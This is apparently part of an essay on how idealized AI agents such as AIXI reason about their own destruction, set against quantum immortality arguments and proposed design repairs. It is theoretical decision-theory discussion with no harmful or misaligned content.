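According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Papineau argued in later work that surviving a quantum gamble should not lead someone to believe in many-worlds. The survivor learns "I survived", which was no more likely on many-worlds than on any other interpretation. Treating the evidence as "somebody survived", which many-worlds guarantees, would discard information.

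The preprint's reply is that this argument needs a deep fact about which successor is really you, and many defenders of many-worlds deny that there is one. If there is no such fact, and nobody is on the fatal branch, "I am the survivor" means only "the survivor is the survivor".

The disagreement affects p as well as belief in many-worlds. If the agent that begins 1% sure that RISKY is harmless survives ten presses and treats its survival as ordinary evidence, it ends up 91% sure and values the next press at about 9.6 points. If it is instead certain that many-worlds is true and that an atom decides each press, and it counts only the fact that somebody survived, it learns nothing, because a deadly button would also leave a survivor on some branch. It remains 1% sure that RISKY is harmless, values the next press at 5.05 points and goes back to SAFE, provided it averages over all outcomes when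 it chooses.

So the immortalist account of the past can make an agent more cautious than ordinary learning would. But an agent that discards fatal outcomes when it chooses will press RISKY whatever it concludes about its past. These are separate mistakes, if they are mistakes, and in this example they have opposite effects on how cautious the agent is.

The preprint's main thought experiment combines them. Decades from now, the world runs on a new kind of fusion reactor. After the reactors have been running for over twenty years, physicists adopt a theory which implies that they trigger vacuum decay so often that everyone should expect to die within five minutes. Eventually people conclude that the theory and many-worlds are both true. Most of them stop worrying, and many come to believe they will always find themselves alive.

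Twenty years contain about two million five-minute periods, so ordinary updating should have turned even a tiny initial doubt about the theory into near certainty that it was wrong. In the story the theory is right, but the characters would have needed extraordinary evidence to know that.

The preprint takes their calm as a sign that believing in quantum immortality is easier to live with than rejecting it. But only survivors are around to be calm, so asking them is like collecting opinions of RISKY only from the agents that came back. The preprint considers the objection that these people are freak observers, and answers that if no fact settles which attitude is rational, they haven't missed any truth. That may be so for their attitude to the next five minutes, but it doesn't make their survival a fair test of the attitude.

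### Renormalising too early

Lewis's own explanation of why you should get into the box is that, before you get in, your probability of coming out unharmed is already 100%. The fatal branch contains no successor of yours, so he says that the probabilities of the other outcomes must be "renormalized until they sum to one". If w is the weight of a branch on which you have a successor, its new probability is

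w / (total weight of all branches on which you have a successor).

Normalisation likewise divides the probability of each possible percept by the total probability of all percepts. If the missing probability means death, the agent receives a percept exactly when it has a successor, so the two formulas describe the same operation. For RISKY, both divide 1/2 by 1/2 and give a survival probability of 1.

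Papineau calls Lewis's step "premature renormalization", and the error is in the timing. A person who has come out of the box is right to be certain of having survived, but would have been wrong to be certain an hour earlier, when the chance of dying was still 50%. Likewise, an agent that has received a green light can condition on having received it. But before it chooses a button, it would be wrong to condition on receiving some percept, because the choice affects whether a percept will arrive.

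With a single press and d at zero, normalising divides each button's value by the chance of surviving it. SAFE stays at 6, while RISKY doubles from 5 to 10. If both buttons were equally dangerous, both values would rise by the same factor and the choice would not change. The error therefore depends on how much the options differ in danger. If RISKY killed 99 times in 100, it would be worth 0.1 points, but its normalised value would still be 10.

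Designers have reasons to normalise that are unrelated to death. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter note that redistributing the missing probability could improve the predictions of AIXI's mixture of hypotheses. Their theorem about joint AIXI is a case where normalisation helps a predictor learn. A designer could normalise to improve prediction and end up with an agent that treats RISKY as Lewis's volunteer treats the box.

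An agent can avoid this by using different probabilities for forecasting and for choosing. "If another percept arrives, it will be green with probability 2/3" can be a good forecast, and the agent can still choose using the original probabilities, which include the chance that no percept arrives.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* draws a similar distinction between what will happen and what my successors, given that I have some, should expect to experience. It compares the second question to asking what kind of home you could give a child if you had one, where your income in the futures in which you stay childless is irrelevant. The comparison is a fair defence of the question, but someone deciding whether to have a child can't ignore the childless futures, and an agent deciding whether to press RISKY is in the same position. The preprint's answer would be that it is rational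 to care only about futures one experiences, but that is the claim under dispute.

### Without a guaranteed successor

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, objects that if we should not expect death because we can't experience it, we should not expect it in a world without branches either. The preprint replies that only many-worlds guarantees a survivor somewhere. If psychological continuity is what matters in personal identity, as Derek Parfit argued, the person in the box then carries on without a break and just doesn't split in two.

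An agent in a single world can't make this reply. If a thousand such agents press RISKY, about 500 have no successor anywhere. Such an agent also can't use the preprint's answer to Papineau, which is that many-worlds contains only branch weights, not objective chances, and that how these weights should guide choices is the point in dispute. In a single world where RISKY kills at random half the time, the objective chance of death is 1/2, and Papineau's objection applies in full.

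If many-worlds is true and the agent's 1/2 comes from an atom, the agent may have a guaranteed successor. But the 1/2 may instead reflect only the agent's ignorance of how somebody wired the buttons. In that case, if the wire does lead to the weight, the agent dies on practically every branch, except the few where the wire fails, so there is no half of the branches on which it collects 10 points. Normalisation treats these two kinds of uncertainty alike.

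The preprint concedes that believers in quantum immortality look less rational to an outside observer, since they would risk their lives for trivial gains, but replies that this judgment assumes they ought to value survival on all branches. A person may be free to reject that assumption, but the owner of a thousand machines has usually decided what the machines are for. If they are for collecting points, SAFE brings in more.

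### Does the anvil agent make the same mistake?

The anvil problem partly fits the same explanation, that AIXI would damage its own hardware because it anticipates only futures in which it is still observing. Normalisation removes the measure loss from a model, so a normalised agent predicts percepts without end, just as the agent in the anvil problem does. It might be impossible to tell from the predictions alone how the agent arrived at them.

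But the two agents can value RISKY differently. The anvil agent still forecasts a reward f after the weight lands, while the normalised agent has deleted that outcome, so they agree only if f is 10. At EXIT, which is always fatal, the anvil agent still has a forecast, but normalisation is undefined.

They also need different fixes. If a designer stops normalising, RISKY regains the missing half of its probability and the agent presses SAFE. The anvil agent is not missing any probability, so telling it to count every outcome would not help.

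### Six designs

The table applies the four questions to the designs discussed so far. The last column assumes the original choice and an agent that knows p is 1/2.

| Design | Is the event in the model? | Value of the end | Estimate of the danger | Fatal outcomes in the average? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No death event | No | None; a forecast f takes its place | None for its own end | There are none to include | SAFE if f is below 2, RISKY if above |
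| Measure loss kept | Yes, if hypotheses stop where the agent would die | 0 | Tends to fall as the agent survives | Yes | SAFE |
| Probabilities normalised | No, normalisation removes it | Has no effect | Always zero | No | RISKY |
| Explicit death state | Yes | The designer's choice | Tends to fall as the agent survives | Yes | SAFE if d is below 2 |
| Episodic learner with an outside recorder | Not needed, because the recorder has it | Whatever the training program assigns, often 0 | Accurate with enough complete records | Yes | SAFE if d is below 2 |
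| Language model | Yes, from human writing | Not fixed | From the prompt or human writing | Unknown | Not determined |

A falling estimate of danger is not an error in itself, since survival is evidence of safety.

An explicit death state also protects an agent against normalisation. In the construction by Martin and colleagues, the death percept receives exactly the missing probability, so the total for RISKY is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. This works only if the designer adds the death state before normalising, because normalising first leaves no missing probability to assign to it.

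The entry for the episodic learner assumes that the training program uses its records properly. The contrastive method described earlier had records of its crashes, but it rescaled the weights of the remaining states to total 1, which brought the error back. Language models learn from human writing, which includes work by people who dread death, followers of Epicurus and defenders of quantum immortality. This writing gives a model the concept of dying but doesn't settle what d should be or which outcomes to average over.

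### What each repair leaves alone

If an agent's model has no event for its own death, no other fix will work until someone adds one. A designer can do this by adding a death state or admitting hypotheses that halt. The event still needs a value, and the model still has to predict it when the hardware breaks. In the comments on his dialogue, Bensinger says he thinks a hypothesis that halts is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a description of a world that continues without AIXI. Cyan disagreed, arguing that the program that produces the percepts may simulate the whole universe, including times when the agent is absent.

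Choosing a reward for the death state sets d. It doesn't correct an agent's bad estimate of p, though it may hide the error, and it has no effect on an agent that discards the death outcome.

Records kept outside the agent correct p, provided they include the failures. Somebody must still decide what value to assign to a failure, and the records contain little information about a danger that no run has encountered. The agent also has to receive the records, and an agent like AIXI would then have to treat them as evidence about itself.

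Averaging over all outcomes fixes the normalised agent. Its choice then depends on its values for p and d, like any other agent's, and it will press RISKY if it thinks p is 0.9 or d is 4. In a branching world, the averaging rule may also need a philosophical defence. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that the rule's supporters must accept either a richer notion of personal identity or an extra principle about which preferences are rational. A designer can build the rule in without settling that dispute.

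The most ambitious repair is to make the agent value states of the world instead of percepts. jimrandomh proposed this in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, arguing that an agent whose goals refer to a world model could locate itself in that model. Suppose the agent scores a point for each plant that survives the winter. SAFE saves 6 plants. RISKY saves 10 half the time and otherwise destroys the agent, in which case a neighbour rescues 4. The value of destruction, d, is then 4, so RISKY is worth 7 and the agent is right to press it. Without the neighbour, d is 0, RISKY is worth 5, and SAFE is better. The agent works out d from what would happen to the plants, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

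Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI allows values to be assigned to histories, but this does not achieve quite the same thing. If the agent cannot find out about the neighbour, its history ends the same way whether the plants live or die, so both outcomes get the same value. A designer could make that value reflect a guess about the neighbour, but the guess would then be part of the agent's goal rather than its beliefs. Jimrandomh warned of this choice between a wrong goal and a goal with a second learning system hidden inside it.

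Such an agent also has a reason to keep fatal outcomes in its average, because the plants, like Papineau's secret garden, are still there when it is gone. But it would be hard to build. Another commenter, matheist, pointed out that an agent has only its perceptions to work with, so someone must find a way to tie its goal to the plants themselves rather than to its images of them. Houshalter doubted that anyone knew how to write a program that could find a copy of itself in a model of the universe, or how to assign a sensible value to every possible state of that model. An agent that cares about the plants can still be wrong about how often the weight falls.
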